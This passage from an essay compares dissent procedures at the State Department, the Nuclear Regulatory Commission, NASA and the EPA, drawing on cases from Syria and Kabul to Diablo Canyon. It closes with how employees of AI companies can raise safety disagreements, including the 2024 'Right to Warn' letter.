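Kopp's claim about politics also fits the travel ban memo better. The Times reported that many diplomats used it to express a broader grievance that the administration was sidelining their department. Van Buren reported that some signers did not see the final text until it leaked, because someone had merged several versions. A Secretary who wanted to discuss the argument would have had trouble finding anyone who could speak for all the signers.

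The 51 signatures on the 2016 Syria memo did not stop it from working as advice, because Kerry could invite a handful of specialists to his office and question them about their proposal. The publicity did more damage than the number of signatures. Ed Royce, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that "President Obama's own State Department" thought the policy was failing, though only 51 officials had signed. A former senior official told Reuters that such leaks weaken a president's trust in the people who serve him. The leak also made it awkward for Kerry to support the diplomats, since he did not want to appear to disagree with Obama.

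Publicity also had some benefits. The Congressional Research Service noted that the leaks encouraged wider debate and scrutiny of both policies. The lawyers' argument over Syria was better than anything in the memo, and it happened only because the lawyers could read the draft. Kerry might not have met the signers so quickly if the story had stayed out of the newspapers. But the channel's confidentiality rules prevent this kind of debate, and officials who expect to read a dissent in the press have a reason to answer it with a press statement.

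The best reply to Kopp is that the number of signatures is useful information. In VOA's *Over 1,000 State Department Personnel Officially Dissent to Immigration Order* (2017), Ford called the numbers on the travel ban memo a clear sign of widespread concern. Kirby had told VOA (2016) that 51 signatures showed that Syria mattered "to a lot of the people who work here". A leader who gets one objection may reasonably wonder whether the author is a crank, but that is harder to believe about 51 people who have spent years on the subject.

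How much a leader can learn from a dissent memo depends on who signs it. The 51 who signed the Syria memo were close to the problem, so their agreement was some evidence that the policy was failing. The thousand who signed the travel ban memo included consular officers who knew the visa system well, but also many people with no special knowledge of it. Their signatures were better evidence of how staff felt about the ban than of whether it would work. Morale matters to a Secretary whose staff must carry out the policy, but the total is hard to interpret even as a measure of opinion, because nobody knows how many employees read the draft and declined to sign. Adding hundreds of names did not improve the argument, and each round of forwarding made a leak more likely.

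Signing in large numbers may also protect employees. The department could not easily dismiss 1,000 people, and a junior officer who would never write a dissent alone may be willing to sign one with many others. The protection is weaker against reprisals that are hard to prove. Veteran diplomats told the Times that selection for ambassadorships was so competitive and subjective that nobody could prove why a candidate had lost, and some employees refused to sign for that reason. Newspapers published both memos without names, but the department's leaders knew who had signed and could deny one signer a promotion without acting against the rest.

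## Afghanistan, Gaza and USAID: the channel from 2021 to 2026

On 13 July 2021, 23 Americans at the embassy in Kabul sent Secretary Blinken a classified dissent message. President Joe Biden had ordered American troops out of Afghanistan by 31 August, and the Taliban were capturing territory quickly. The signers warned that the Afghan army might collapse and that Kabul might fall soon after the deadline. They asked the department to speed up the evacuation of Afghans who had worked for the United States, to collect their personal details in advance, and to use stronger language about Taliban atrocities.

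The Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August. The Wall Street Journal revealed the message four days later, while crowds of Afghans were trying to get into the airport. The signers had been right about the danger and, if anything, too optimistic about how much time was left.

The episode showed that the channel's normal timetable can be too slow for an urgent warning. A substantive reply normally takes 30 to 60 working days, so a reply to the 13 July message would normally have come no earlier than 24 August, nine days after Kabul fell. Blinken read the message soon after it arrived, according to the newspaper. He told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in September that he had replied, that the department was already doing some of what the signers proposed, and that the signers had not predicted a collapse before the troops left.

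The last point is accurate but doesn't answer the warning. If Kabul might fall in September, the department needed to get the most vulnerable Afghans out by August. On 14 July, the day after the signers wrote, the White House announced an operation to fly out Afghan visa applicants. The signers probably deserve little credit, because Biden had said on 8 July that such flights would begin that month. They may have hastened later steps, but outsiders can't tell without the text of the message and the reply.

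### How Congress got to read the Kabul message

Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, became chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January 2023 and in March subpoenaed the message and the reply. The department offered a classified briefing and a written summary. McCaul found these inadequate and prepared to hold Blinken in contempt of Congress. In May the department offered to let McCaul and the committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, read the message with the signers' names removed. McCaul postponed the contempt vote but insisted that the other members be allowed to read the message too, and in June the department agreed to let the whole committee read it on similar terms.

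Blinken's department argued that employees would stop writing candidly if they expected Congress to read their messages. The retired diplomat made a similar argument in Just Security, writing that Congress could investigate the withdrawal without compromising the channel. McCaul replied that he wanted to know what the department's leaders had heard and when, and did not need the names. He had good reason to want the original, because the officials whose decisions he was investigating had written the summary.

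Removing the names addressed only part of the department's concern. It protected the signers from public attack, although colleagues could probably guess some of the names because the signers all worked at one embassy in the same summer. A future author might still worry that the opposing party would quote the message against the Secretary, and a Secretary might then prefer not to receive bad news in writing. This concern is reasonable but hard to test, because the department does not regularly publish message counts, which would show whether employees wrote fewer after June 2023.

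The department's legal position was also weak. Under the 1980 Act, the right to dissent gives no authority to withhold information from Congress, so the department had to rely on a more general claim of confidentiality. McCaul's committee members read the actual text, though the signers stayed anonymous. Pike's committee got less in 1975, when Kissinger gave it only a document that mixed Boyatt's memorandum with other people's papers.

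### Gaza: a hearing without a change

Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, and Israel responded by bombing and then invading Gaza. By mid-November the New York Times had counted at least three dissent messages to Blinken about American support for the war. Axios obtained one in which 100 signatories from the State Department and USAID accused Biden of spreading misinformation. Politico obtained another memo, in which diplomats asked Washington to support a ceasefire and to criticise Israel in public as well as in private.

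Blinken wrote to all staff on 13 November that "we're listening" and that what they shared was informing policy. He and other senior officials also met employees to discuss the war.

Some of those who resigned had used these opportunities and thought them worthless. Annelle Sheline, who worked in the department's human rights bureau, left in March 2024. She told the Washington Post that she had raised her concerns in dissent messages and at staff forums, but decided this was pointless as long as the United States kept supplying weapons. Josh Paul, who worked on arms transfers, had resigned the previous October, less than two weeks into the war. He said that earlier controversial sales had led to real argument inside the department and that this time he saw no appetite for it.

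Stacy Gilbert, a specialist in humanitarian aid, resigned in May 2024 after the department told Congress that Israel was not blocking aid to Gaza, a finding she considered plainly false. Her complaint was closer to a misconduct report than to a policy disagreement, because she was accusing officials of misinforming Congress. A dissent message would have been a poor way to pursue it, since the Policy Planning Staff does not investigate facts.

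Dissenters who resign and speak to newspapers are not a fair sample, because a colleague who found the reply persuasive had no reason to call a reporter. Biden held back one shipment of large bombs in May 2024 while continuing most military aid, and no public evidence connects that decision to the dissents. Still, Ahmed and Blinken both say that Blinken read every message as Secretary. The Gaza dissenters had about as receptive a reader as the channel can offer, and several of them concluded that being heard was of no use to them.

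### The message against dismantling USAID

Trump ordered a 90-day pause in almost all foreign aid when he returned to office on 20 January 2025. He assigned the businessman Elon Musk to dismantle USAID, which both men accused of waste and abuse. The administration reviewed 6,200 multiyear awards and decided to end nearly 5,800 of them, worth $54 billion, according to *US Diplomats Join Letter To Marco Rubio To Protest Dismantling Of USAID*, a Reuters story published by NDTV.

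In early March more than 700 diplomats and civil servants signed a dissent message to the new Secretary, Marco Rubio. They asked him to stop dismantling USAID, restore foreign aid, resume vital programmes and halt the layoffs. "We dissent not out of opposition to the administration," they wrote, according to The Bulwark's *Hundreds of State Dept. Officials Sign Dissent Cable*. They argued that the cuts left openings for China and Russia and endangered American personnel abroad. They also said that unpaid invoices were hurting American contractors and making the government look like an unreliable partner.

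The signers combined this policy disagreement with a claim that the layoffs violated federal workplace protections. Under the 1998 rules, a claim of lawbreaking belongs with the inspector general. Many signers were also defending their own jobs, so a sceptical reader could easily discount them. But several of the ten authors knew the subject unusually well and could judge what ending thousands of awards would involve. Andrea Capellán and Andrea Cristancho managed contracts and grants at USAID's mission in Mexico, and Jessica Carlson was deputy director of the office that did the same work in Ukraine.

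The Bulwark had the text while the organisers were still collecting signatures. Some people signed anonymously, which the organisers of earlier mass messages do not seem to have allowed. Signing anonymously is safer for the employee, but a Secretary cannot check whether the signer is an expert or even an employee.

Capellán later said that Secretary of State Rubio had publicly denied the message existed. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) printed the accusation without quoting Rubio's words or giving a date, so it rests on Capellán's account. When Reuters asked about the message, a department spokesperson answered, "We do not comment on leaked internal communication," which comes close to confirming that it was real. Rubio might conceivably have spoken before the authors filed the final version. But if he denied a message the department had already received, the authors had no obvious remedy.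 The rules entitle them to an acknowledgement and a reply from the Secretary's own policy office, and no reply appears to have become public.

AFSA gave the ten authors its 2025 award for constructive dissent by mid-level officers, and most of them collected it in person on 1 October. *The Foreign Service Journal* credited them with starting discussions inside the government and prompting congressional inquiries, but did not name any of the inquiries. Eric Burkett, one of the ten, was proud of taking a stand "no matter how fruitless it appears to have been". His assessment is more convincing than the *Journal*'s, since USAID formally closed that year. The signers' side did better in court. On the day the message became public, the Supreme Court let stand an order requiring the administration to pay about $2 billion for work contractors had already done.

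Burkett also had an onward assignment to Porto Alegre, Brazil, when the magazine published its profile. One career is weak evidence, but it suggests that signing did not automatically end employment.

### Fidelity as a standard for promotion

In July 2025 the department added "fidelity" to its standards for evaluating Foreign Service officers. Managers must assess an officer's commitment to "completely aligning oneself and one's team to the most current" government goals, according to Raw Story's *Rubio's State Dept flirting with criminal investigation as staffers investigated* (2026), which drew on reporting by the Washington Sun. The standard also rewards "protecting and promoting executive power". *Rubio’s State Department Illegally Makes Voting for Trump a Promotion Requirement*, a hostile commentary by Executive Watch (2026), added that the scorecard links to a White House list of Trump's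 executive orders.

*Secret Trump Loyalty Test for U.S. Diplomats Revealed* (Kimmins, 2026) quotes the department's own definition of fidelity, which a spokesperson gave to the Sun. The spokesperson said fidelity means upholding the Constitution and the law and carrying out policy with loyalty to the American people. The spokesperson denied that it had anything to do with partisan behaviour and described it as "executing the president's vision for foreign policy".

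Much of this is an old and reasonable expectation. AFSA's board promised Nixon full support in implementing his policies. But a supervisor can observe whether an officer implements a policy, while aligning oneself with it sounds more like a state of mind. A consular officer might enforce a new visa rule perfectly and also write a dissent message explaining why the rule is a mistake. That officer would have implemented the policy completely, but the supervisor would decide whether the officer was completely aligned with it. The manual's ban on penalising dissent gives the officer a defence only if the officer can show that the dissent was the reason for a low mark.

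An officer who objects to the fidelity standard would also struggle to challenge it through the Dissent Channel, which excludes most personnel matters. Carrie Muntean, a senior officer whom the department had abruptly removed from a post in Brazil, circulated a 20-page paper before retiring in April 2025 that proposed, among other changes, having a committee approve such removals. Muntean told The Foreign Service Journal (2026) that the department had no good structure for dissent about how it treats people, since the channel "exists only for policy concerns".

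### What diplomats told AFSA

The administration discontinued the government's workforce survey in 2025, so the American Foreign Service Association ran one. In its *At the Breaking Point* (2025), 98 percent of respondents reported lower morale since January. Seventy-seven percent called the fidelity standard a major or moderate concern, and 86 percent said the same of the changes to the Foreign Affairs Manual.

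These figures may be skewed. AFSA sent the questionnaire to its 6,484 active-duty members, and 2,102 of them, or 32 percent, answered. Unhappy members had more reason to reply than contented ones. The survey excluded employees who don't belong to AFSA and people who had already left, including nearly everyone at USAID. AFSA was also in dispute with the administration over its own rights and used the results to lobby Congress.

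By a rough calculation, the share of members concerned about the fidelity standard could be anywhere from about 25 percent, if none of those who did not reply were concerned, to about 93 percent, if all of them were. Even the lowest figure represents some 1,600 diplomats. AFSA did not say how many members had used the Dissent Channel or would be afraid to.

A second survey, in August and September 2026, drew 1,061 responses, about half as many as the first. Staff departures could explain some of the fall, and AFSA may also have lost members because it can no longer collect dues from State Department employees through payroll. Some people may have been afraid to answer; AFSA's president, John Dinkelman, thanked those "who worried about speaking up at all". *Shrinking diplomatic workforce fears career expertise being sidelined by political leadership* (Heckman, 2026) reports that about 97 percent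 of respondents described a decline in morale. Yet 64 percent would choose the Foreign Service again, slightly more than the 62 percent who said so in 2025, so the respondents were not all people who had given up on the job.

The American Foreign Service Association's *Trust is Gone* (2026) reports that some respondents said reports from the field now had to reflect Washington's political views and that unwelcome news went unreported. Hydle remembered the same problem from Saigon in 1967. It does more damage than a shortage of dissent messages, because a Secretary can do without formal dissents if ordinary cables are honest. AlterNet, summarising a Politico report, also described a "pervasive sense of fear at many posts" about voicing even basic policy disagreements.

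*America's Diplomats* (The Steady State and Cekuta, 2026) reports that 71 percent of respondents to the 2026 survey were also concerned that someone was monitoring their activities or communications. AFSA presented this as apprehension, without proof that monitoring had occurred. Even mistaken fear can keep people quiet, especially when using the channel means putting their names on a document in the department's own computer system.

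No dissent message from 2026 appears to have become public, although diplomats had much to disagree about. In February, before the United States began hostilities with Iran, the department's leaders decided not to evacuate Foreign Service families from several Middle Eastern posts, which AFSA says left members feeling betrayed. As in 1983 and 1984, the silence is hard to interpret. Some employees may be writing messages and keeping them confidential, as the rules require.

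### Questions about voting

In October 2026 the Washington Sun reported that the department had asked some diplomats seeking mid-level and senior positions how they voted in the last three presidential elections. Officials reportedly made clear that only Trump voters were eligible and that a donation to Democrats would disqualify a candidate. Federal law forbids personnel decisions based on political affiliation.

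The Sun had six current and former officials as sources, three of whom had spoken directly with people who were asked. AFSA had also heard anecdotes about senior members who were asked political questions in interviews and did not get the jobs. These accounts justify an investigation, but they are second-hand, and no candidate appears to have described such an interview publicly under their own name.

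Accounts of the department's response differ. Raw Story reported that a spokesperson declined to comment on the voting questions. Executive Watch adds that the department dismissed the story as resting on an "absurd premise". The Steady State, a group of former national security officials, says in its press release *The Steady State Asks State Department Office of Inspector General to Investigate* (2026) that the department denied the reports. The group asked the acting inspector general to preserve the relevant records and find out whether the questioning took place. Democrats in Congress were preparing their own inquiry.

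If the reports are true, they matter for dissent even though none of the questions concerned a dissent message. An officer who believes that a vote cast in private can block a promotion will also see a risk in signing a criticism of the president's policy.

### The department's case against leakers

Tommy Pigott, a department spokesman, responded to the story about the interviews by telling Kimmins that Rubio "values candid insights" but would not tolerate employees who used their positions to undermine an elected president's objectives. He said those who complained to reporters had proved that they could not "be trusted with sensitive information".

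This argument deserves a better hearing than diplomats usually give it. The Syria, travel ban, Kabul, Gaza and USAID messages all reached the press, two before anyone had filed them. The leaks came under presidents of both parties, and opponents of each administration used them. Rubio had reason to expect that anything controversial would soon leak to the press, and a Secretary who expects leaks will naturally consult fewer people. Voters also chose the president, and career staff who lose an internal argument have no mandate to continue it in public.

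Pigott nevertheless conflated two kinds of disclosure. Giving a confidential dissent message to a reporter breaks the channel's rules, but telling a reporter that officials asked about one's vote is an allegation of lawbreaking, which the public has an interest in hearing. Pigott also attributed the conduct of a few to everyone. One person with a copy was enough to leak the USAID message, so most of the 700 signers may have lost the department's trust even though they kept the message confidential.

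The leaders of the Open Forum told Kissinger in 1974 that excluding officers from decisions would produce more leaks. If they were right, and Pigott is right that leaks justify exclusion, then exclusion and leaks each lead to more of the other. A Secretary can break this cycle more easily than employees can, because he or she can decide to consult them, while a thousand employees cannot guarantee that none of them will leak.

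### Who can take the protections away

By late 2026 the department had changed several of the conditions that had made the Dissent Channel reasonably safe to use, which could discourage dissent. As far as is publicly known, it had not abolished the channel itself.

| Protection | Who controls it | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Channel procedures in the manual | The Secretary | Other chapters still refer to the channel |
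| Evaluation standards | The department | Include "fidelity" since July 2025 |
| AFSA's bargaining rights | The president, unless Congress legislates | Removed by executive order |
| Inspector general | The president | An acting official in charge in October |
| Freedom to submit a dissent | Congress | In the 1980 Act, without a right to a reply |
| Congressional oversight | The majority party in each chamber | Democrats preparing an inquiry into the promotion interviews |

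Before it lost its bargaining rights, AFSA could have demanded negotiations over a new evaluation standard. By December 2025 it was unable to push back against the administration's cuts, Kelemen (2025) reported for NPR in *Survey finds low morale among U.S. diplomats after sweeping job cuts*. It could still publish surveys, give awards and go to court, but these come after a decision and give AFSA no say in making it.

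Dissenters have also lost informal protection from senior colleagues. Such colleagues rescued Boyatt's career after Kissinger removed him. The American Foreign Service Association estimates that the senior ranks shrank from about 1,200 officers to 725 between January 2025 and October 2026. A junior dissenter now has fewer experienced officers who can vouch for their work or arrange a transfer away from an angry superior.

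Controls held by Congress are harder for a Secretary to remove, but Congress uses them unevenly. McCaul subpoenaed the Kabul message after Republicans won the House from Biden's party. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat commenting on the American Foreign Service Association's *The State of the U.S. Foreign Service* (2026), pointed to "a new majority in Congress". He called for protecting diplomats from political retaliation and holding accountable those responsible for weakening American diplomacy. That majority could demand the department's reply to the USAID message on the terms McCaul accepted, with the names removed. A diplomat who dissents while the president's party controls both chambers may have to wait years, through several meetings of the promotion board, before a committee takes an interest.

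## Technical agencies where a dissent must be decided

An engineer who dissents at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear power plants, is entitled to a ruling, whereas a diplomat who uses the Dissent Channel is entitled only to a reply. In *Stifling Dissent*, Van Schooten and Schwellenbach (2020) compared the dissent procedures of six federal agencies for the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, and found that some agencies owe dissenters a ruling and others only a reply.

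Some agencies have what the two investigators call a reporting mechanism. It lets an opinion reach leaders without going through managers who might have blocked it, and the leaders owe the author little more than an answer. Other agencies have a resolution mechanism, in which someone investigates the disputed question and the agency then decides its official position. Resolution takes longer and uses more of senior managers' time, but it is "much more likely to result in identifiable changes".

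Van Schooten and Schwellenbach found few public success stories. Their best example from the State Department was a 2013 message by the diplomat David Holmes, who argued that an overlapping division of authority for Afghanistan and Pakistan was hampering American diplomacy. According to AFSA, the message led the department's leaders to reassess their approach to the region.

### Why engineers get rulings

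Mechanisms for resolving dissents exist mostly where disagreements are technical, and the main examples are at the NRC and NASA. Suppose two engineers disagree about whether a pump would survive an earthquake. Both accept the same physics and usually the same engineering code, so a third engineer can check their calculations and say who is right. Two diplomats may agree on all the facts but disagree about recognising a military government because one cares more about democracy and the other about stability, so a panel could not settle their dispute by checking calculations.

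Disasters have also pushed technical agencies towards formal procedures for handling dissent. The NRC created its procedure in 1980, a year after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. NASA set up a safety reporting system after the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, and added a way of resolving dissents after the loss of Columbia in 2003. When a reactor or a shuttle fails, investigators can often find an engineer who warned of the problem, and the agency then has to explain why nobody dealt with it.

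A dissent doesn't have to be technical for an agency to decide it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also accepts dissents about law, policy and administrative support. But it can compare a decision with detailed regulations and licences, which a foreign ministry mostly lacks.

### How the NRC reaches a decision

Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff who object to a draft can formally refuse to concur with it. Once the agency has adopted a position, they can file a differing professional opinion, a written objection that a senior manager must decide. Between 2010 and 2018, staff filed an average of almost 15 objections to drafts and a little over three differing professional opinions a year.

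The NRC (2023) set out the full procedure in a management directive. Dissenters must normally try informal discussion first. They then complete a form describing the agency's position, what is wrong with it, what could happen if nothing changes and what the agency should do instead. They can prepare the form during working hours. Those who want to conceal their identity can ask a manager to file on their behalf, but the procedure doesn't cover fully anonymous submissions.

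A programme manager screens the form. Allegations of fraud or misconduct go to the inspector general, and the manager can reject an issue the agency has already considered, unless there is significant new information. The manager may also bring the dissenter and the deciding official together to try to settle the matter quickly.

If they don't settle, the agency appoints a panel, normally of three people. The chair is a senior manager or adviser, usually from another office, and may not be the dissenter's immediate supervisor or that supervisor's boss. Members should understand the subject and, as far as possible, should have had no part in forming the disputed position. Dissenters can list people they would like on the panel, and one member should come from that list. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making* points out that this guarantees the dissenter's nominees will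 never be a majority, but a panel on which they were a majority would be no more impartial.

The panel and the dissenter first agree on a written summary of the issues, which makes it harder for the panel to substitute an easier question. Panel members may read internal records, interview staff and consult outside experts. Under the directive, they must disregard the dissenter's qualifications and possible motives.

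Their report is not binding. The head of the office or region that issued the disputed document normally makes the decision, and so may be judging the work of his or her own staff, which is the procedure's most serious weakness. The official must at least explain the decision in enough detail for an independent reader to follow and set dates for any follow-up work. An employee who loses has 15 business days to appeal, usually to the executive director for operations, the agency's top career manager. Contractors can file a dissent but cannot appeal. As at the State Department, dissenters must carry out the decision even if they still disagree with it.

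When the case closes, the dissenter can ask the NRC to publish the file, with or without their name, but managers decide what to release. In one published file, the dissenter submitted the dissent in October 2008, the panel reported the following May, the decision came two weeks later, and the dissenter appealed in June. A reader can follow the whole argument, whereas the State Department can withhold a dissent message for 25 years.

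### From six months to one

The 2023 directive set a target of 135 business days (about six months) for a decision. It allowed ten days each for screening, informal settlement and choosing a panel, then 75 for the panel's report and 30 for the decision. In March 2026 the agency cut the target for the whole process to 11 to 21 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026).

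Congress had told the NRC to let dissents affect its schedules only in proportion to their importance to safety. Mike King, the executive director for operations, said the agency had been slow and that "many of these issues are not all that safety significant". Staff now rank each dissent by its importance to safety and check whether the agency has dealt with the issue before. Reviewers work on nothing else until they finish.

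King said the reviews would be as thorough as before, which is hard to accept without evidence because the panel alone used to have 75 days. Full-time reviewers will be quicker, but a difficult engineering question may still need new calculations or an outside expert. The agency had piloted the changes on two objections to drafts, which took 7.5 business days on average, but Nuclear News mentioned no pilot for differing professional opinions.

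Delay also seems to have bothered dissenters less than managers. Most cases between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days, against a target of 120, yet 89 percent of the dissenters who answered a 2013 survey thought the panel's review was timely. In a 2018 survey, most cared more about the procedure's effectiveness than its efficiency. The best argument for speed is that a reactor usually keeps running while the panel works.

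### The inspector at Diablo Canyon

Michael Peck was the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a two-reactor plant on the California coast. To get a licence for the plant, its owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), had to show that essential equipment would still work after a specified severe earthquake. In 2011 PG&E reported that three nearby faults, including the Shoreline fault, which was unknown until 2008, could shake the plant harder than that earthquake would.

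The NRC's staff concluded that the plant was still safe. During construction, oil company geologists had found another fault, the Hosgri, a few miles offshore, and PG&E had evaluated the plant separately for the stronger shaking it could cause. Shaking from the Shoreline fault would not exceed levels the staff had already reviewed, so they told PG&E to add the Shoreline fault to the plant's safety report as a lesser case of the Hosgri evaluation.

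Peck began objecting in 2012, while the agency's position was still a draft. He filed a differing professional opinion in June 2013, according to the campaign group Friends of the Earth, or on 19 July, according to the New Times, a local newspaper. In the filing, *Differing Professional Opinion*, Peck argued that the NRC had approved the Hosgri evaluation as an exception for that fault alone. Its methods gave more favourable results than those in the licence's main earthquake analysis, so equipment that passed the Hosgri evaluation could fail the main analysis. Comparing only the strength of the shaking was therefore "meaningless". He added that the staff had failed to deal with the other two faults.

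Peck wanted the NRC to make PG&E shut down both reactors until PG&E showed that the equipment would work under the stronger shaking or the NRC granted an exemption. PG&E had already applied to amend its licence to account for the new information, but the NRC had not accepted the application for review.

Peck argued that the plant was operating outside the limits of its licence, which reduced the margin of safety, and that other plant owners could use the case as a precedent. His dissent identified no immediate or significant safety issue, according to the summary in the Santa Barbara Independent's *Diablo’s Former Inspector Explains*. Some of the publicity suggested a broader argument. Friends of the Earth's *Nuclear regulator again rebuffs safety inspectors concerns of quake safety* (2014) described a warning that the plant might not be safe in a strong earthquake.

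The panel ruled against Peck. According to the Santa Barbara Independent, the NRC found in its report that there was more than one appropriate way to evaluate the new information. The agency rejected his appeal and closed the case in September 2014, almost 14 months after he filed his dissent, and both reactors kept running during that time.

In a newspaper article that month, *How the NRC got it wrong on Diablo Canyon*, Peck (2014) wrote that the agency had "carefully considered" his recommendations, although he still thought it had reached the wrong answer. Few State Department dissenters have been able to say that their recommendations were carefully considered. The ruling settled the NRC's position, but it did not show that Peck had misread the licence, because the agency was interpreting its own rules and defending its own earlier decision.

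Publishing the dissent mattered more than the ruling on it. The dissent reached the press in August 2014, and internal NRC emails show officials arranging the urgent release of the case file on 10 September. Friends of the Earth then used the file in court. In its *Petitioner’s Filing of the Underlying Decision From Which the Petition Arises*, the group said the panel's report was the first public evidence that the NRC had approved a change to the plant's safety report without the licence amendment the law required. The group also petitioned the agency to take enforcement action, and the NRC's *Pacific Gas and Electric Company* (2017) shows the agency still dealing with the petition almost three years after Peck lost.

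### What dissenters risked, and what they changed

Other NRC dissenters have had more success. In 2018 an employee objected to the agency's position on testing new kinds of reactor fuel. The first decision went against the employee, but on appeal, in March 2019, the executive director for operations announced several changes to agency processes and praised the employee's critical thinking. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach say that policy changes, clarifications and commendations are not uncommon outcomes of the NRC's procedures, though they do not calculate how often dissenters win.

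The same employees often felt that dissenting had hurt them at work. In a 2016 survey, every respondent who had filed a differing professional opinion reported some negative consequence, such as different duties or exclusion from meetings. In 2013, 75 percent of respondents who had objected to a draft said their performance rating had suffered as a result. So few people use these procedures that the percentages may represent only a handful of employees, and some may have blamed their dissent for a setback that had another cause.

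Surveys of the wider staff are less extreme but still discouraging. In 2015, 20 percent of respondents did not believe they could raise concerns without fear of retaliation. In another survey, 36 percent thought that filing a differing professional opinion did not harm a career, 18 percent thought it did, and 46 percent were unsure. No other agency had published comparable figures, so nobody can say whether diplomats fear retaliation more or less than nuclear engineers do.

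Even a senior manager could meet hostility for dissenting. Troy Pruett, who directed reactor projects in one of the NRC's four regions, filed two dissents about a failed emergency generator at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona. He wrote in 2017 that senior executives had called such filings "nuclear bombs" and said that managers who filed them made staff distrust management. Raymond Gallucci, a scientist who filed three dissents, said he was left out of working groups on subjects in which he was the agency's leading expert. He reported one refusal to let him travel as possible retaliation, and said the inspector general declined to investigate.

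A ruling on the engineering question therefore does little to protect the person who asked for it. It may even put them in more danger, since a manager who loses has a formal defeat on record. But the records also help outsiders. In September 2026, senior Democrats on the congressional appropriations committees asked the NRC for every dissent its staff had filed about its current overhaul of nuclear regulation, and for management's responses.

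### NASA's joint statement

Under NASA's rules for space flight projects, an engineer who disagrees with a decision can accept it, disagree but support it, or raise a formal dissent. A formal dissent does not need a panel. The two sides write a joint statement of the facts they agree on, their competing arguments and their recommendations, and take it to the next level of management for a decision. A dissenter who is still dissatisfied can appeal to each higher level, up to the head of NASA. The decision stays in the project's records. Because both sides must approve the statement, a manager cannot pass on an unfair summary of the engineer's argument. This addresses one failure of the Columbia mission, when engineers wanted photographs of the damaged wing and their requests got no further than the managers above them.

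### Public dissent at the EPA

Staff at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) instead published a declaration of dissent on 30 June 2025, addressed to its head, Lee Zeldin. They accused the EPA of ignoring scientific consensus to benefit polluters, dismantling its research office and promoting a culture of fear. Within days the agency had put about 140 of the signers on leave, complaining among other things that they had used their official titles. It later dismissed several of them.

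The public letter immediately got the signers public attention, which no internal procedure would have given them. It also made them easy to identify and punish, and they got no ruling on whether they were right. A panel of independent scientists could have examined some of their complaints, such as whether a particular EPA finding contradicted the evidence, but it could not have decided whether an elected administration should have a smaller research office.

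### The gap in whistleblower law

Federal whistleblower law would not necessarily have helped them, because it mainly protects reports of misconduct. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, has held that an employee who objects to a policy must show that its impropriety is not "debatable among reasonable people". Almost any genuine policy disagreement fails this test, because reasonable people are on both sides.

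A separate clause protects employees who exercise a legal right to appeal, complain or file a grievance. The Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation against federal employees, told Van Schooten and Schwellenbach that it was "untested" whether the clause covers someone who uses a dissent channel. The Supreme Court held in 2006 that the First Amendment does not stop managers from disciplining public employees for what they say as part of their official duties.

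Van Schooten and Schwellenbach want Congress to protect policy dissent explicitly. Until it does, most dissenters depend for protection on rules written by the agency they are criticising. NRC staff are somewhat better off, because the NRC lists a complaint under the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 as one remedy for reprisal.

### Which AI disputes could a panel decide?

Disagreements at a company that builds advanced AI can also be about facts or judgment. An engineer might believe that a safety test understated a new model's ability to write malicious software because the testers gave the model too few attempts at each task. Researchers who weren't involved in the test could rerun it with more attempts and report the difference. Or the engineer might accept the result but think the model is too dangerous to release, while the company's leaders think its benefits justify the risk. They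 might learn more about the risk from another test, but they would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

| Disagreement | Could a panel decide it? | What the panel could examine |
|---|---|---|
| Is this test result sound? | Yes | The test's design, the raw results and a repeat of the test |
| Did the model see the test questions during training? | Usually | The training data |
| Did the model cross a limit the company had set in writing? | Yes, if the limit is precise | The results and the wording of the limit |
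| Will the safeguards stop a determined attacker? | Partly | Trial attacks, which can prove that a safeguard fails but not that it will always hold |
| How likely is the model to cause serious harm? | Partly | The evidence and reasoning, though experts may still give different odds |
| Is this risk worth taking? | No | Only the facts on which the choice depends |
| Should the company sell the model to an army? | No | Only the likely uses and their effects |

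Many disputes combine these questions. An engineer who asks for two more months of testing is claiming that the extra tests could find a serious fault, and that the chance of finding one justifies the delay. A panel could assess the first claim by checking what similar tests found in earlier models, but the company's leaders would have to decide the second.

A rule written in advance can turn some questions of judgment into questions a panel can answer. If a company has promised not to release a model that scores above a certain level on a test, a panel can check the score, but if it has promised only to keep risks "acceptable", the panel would have to decide what that means. Even a detailed rule leaves room for argument. Peck and the NRC agreed on how hard the ground might shake and on which licence applied, but disagreed about which of two earthquake evaluations the licence allowed the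 staff to use.

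## How employees of AI developers can register disagreement, 2024–2026

Until May 2024, employees leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. The news site Vox revealed the terms that month, as Tom's Guide recounts in *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems*. The ban covered even criticism based on public facts, according to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, Institute for Law & AI, 2025). OpenAI quickly apologised and promised not to enforce the terms.

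Three diplomats resigned over Iraq in 2003, which left them free to tell the public why. A researcher who left OpenAI over a comparable disagreement would have had to give up money to speak as freely.

In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, about OpenAI's other agreements. They wrote that the company could have penalised staff for raising concerns with federal regulators, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. OpenAI replied that it had never tried to bar such disclosures, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

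### The right to warn

Between those two disputes, on 4 June 2024, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter from 13 current and former employees of AI companies. Eleven were from OpenAI, and the four who still worked there signed anonymously.

The signers argued that AI companies knew far more than outsiders about the dangers of their systems and had financial reasons to avoid oversight. Confidentiality agreements stopped staff from warning anyone except the companies themselves. Whistleblower law offered little help because it mainly covered lawbreaking, and many of the dangers that worried the signers were "not yet regulated". They asked companies to accept four principles:

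- Companies would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding financial benefits that staff had earned.
- Staff would have an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent body with relevant expertise.
- Staff could also raise concerns in public, provided they protected trade secrets.
- Companies would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

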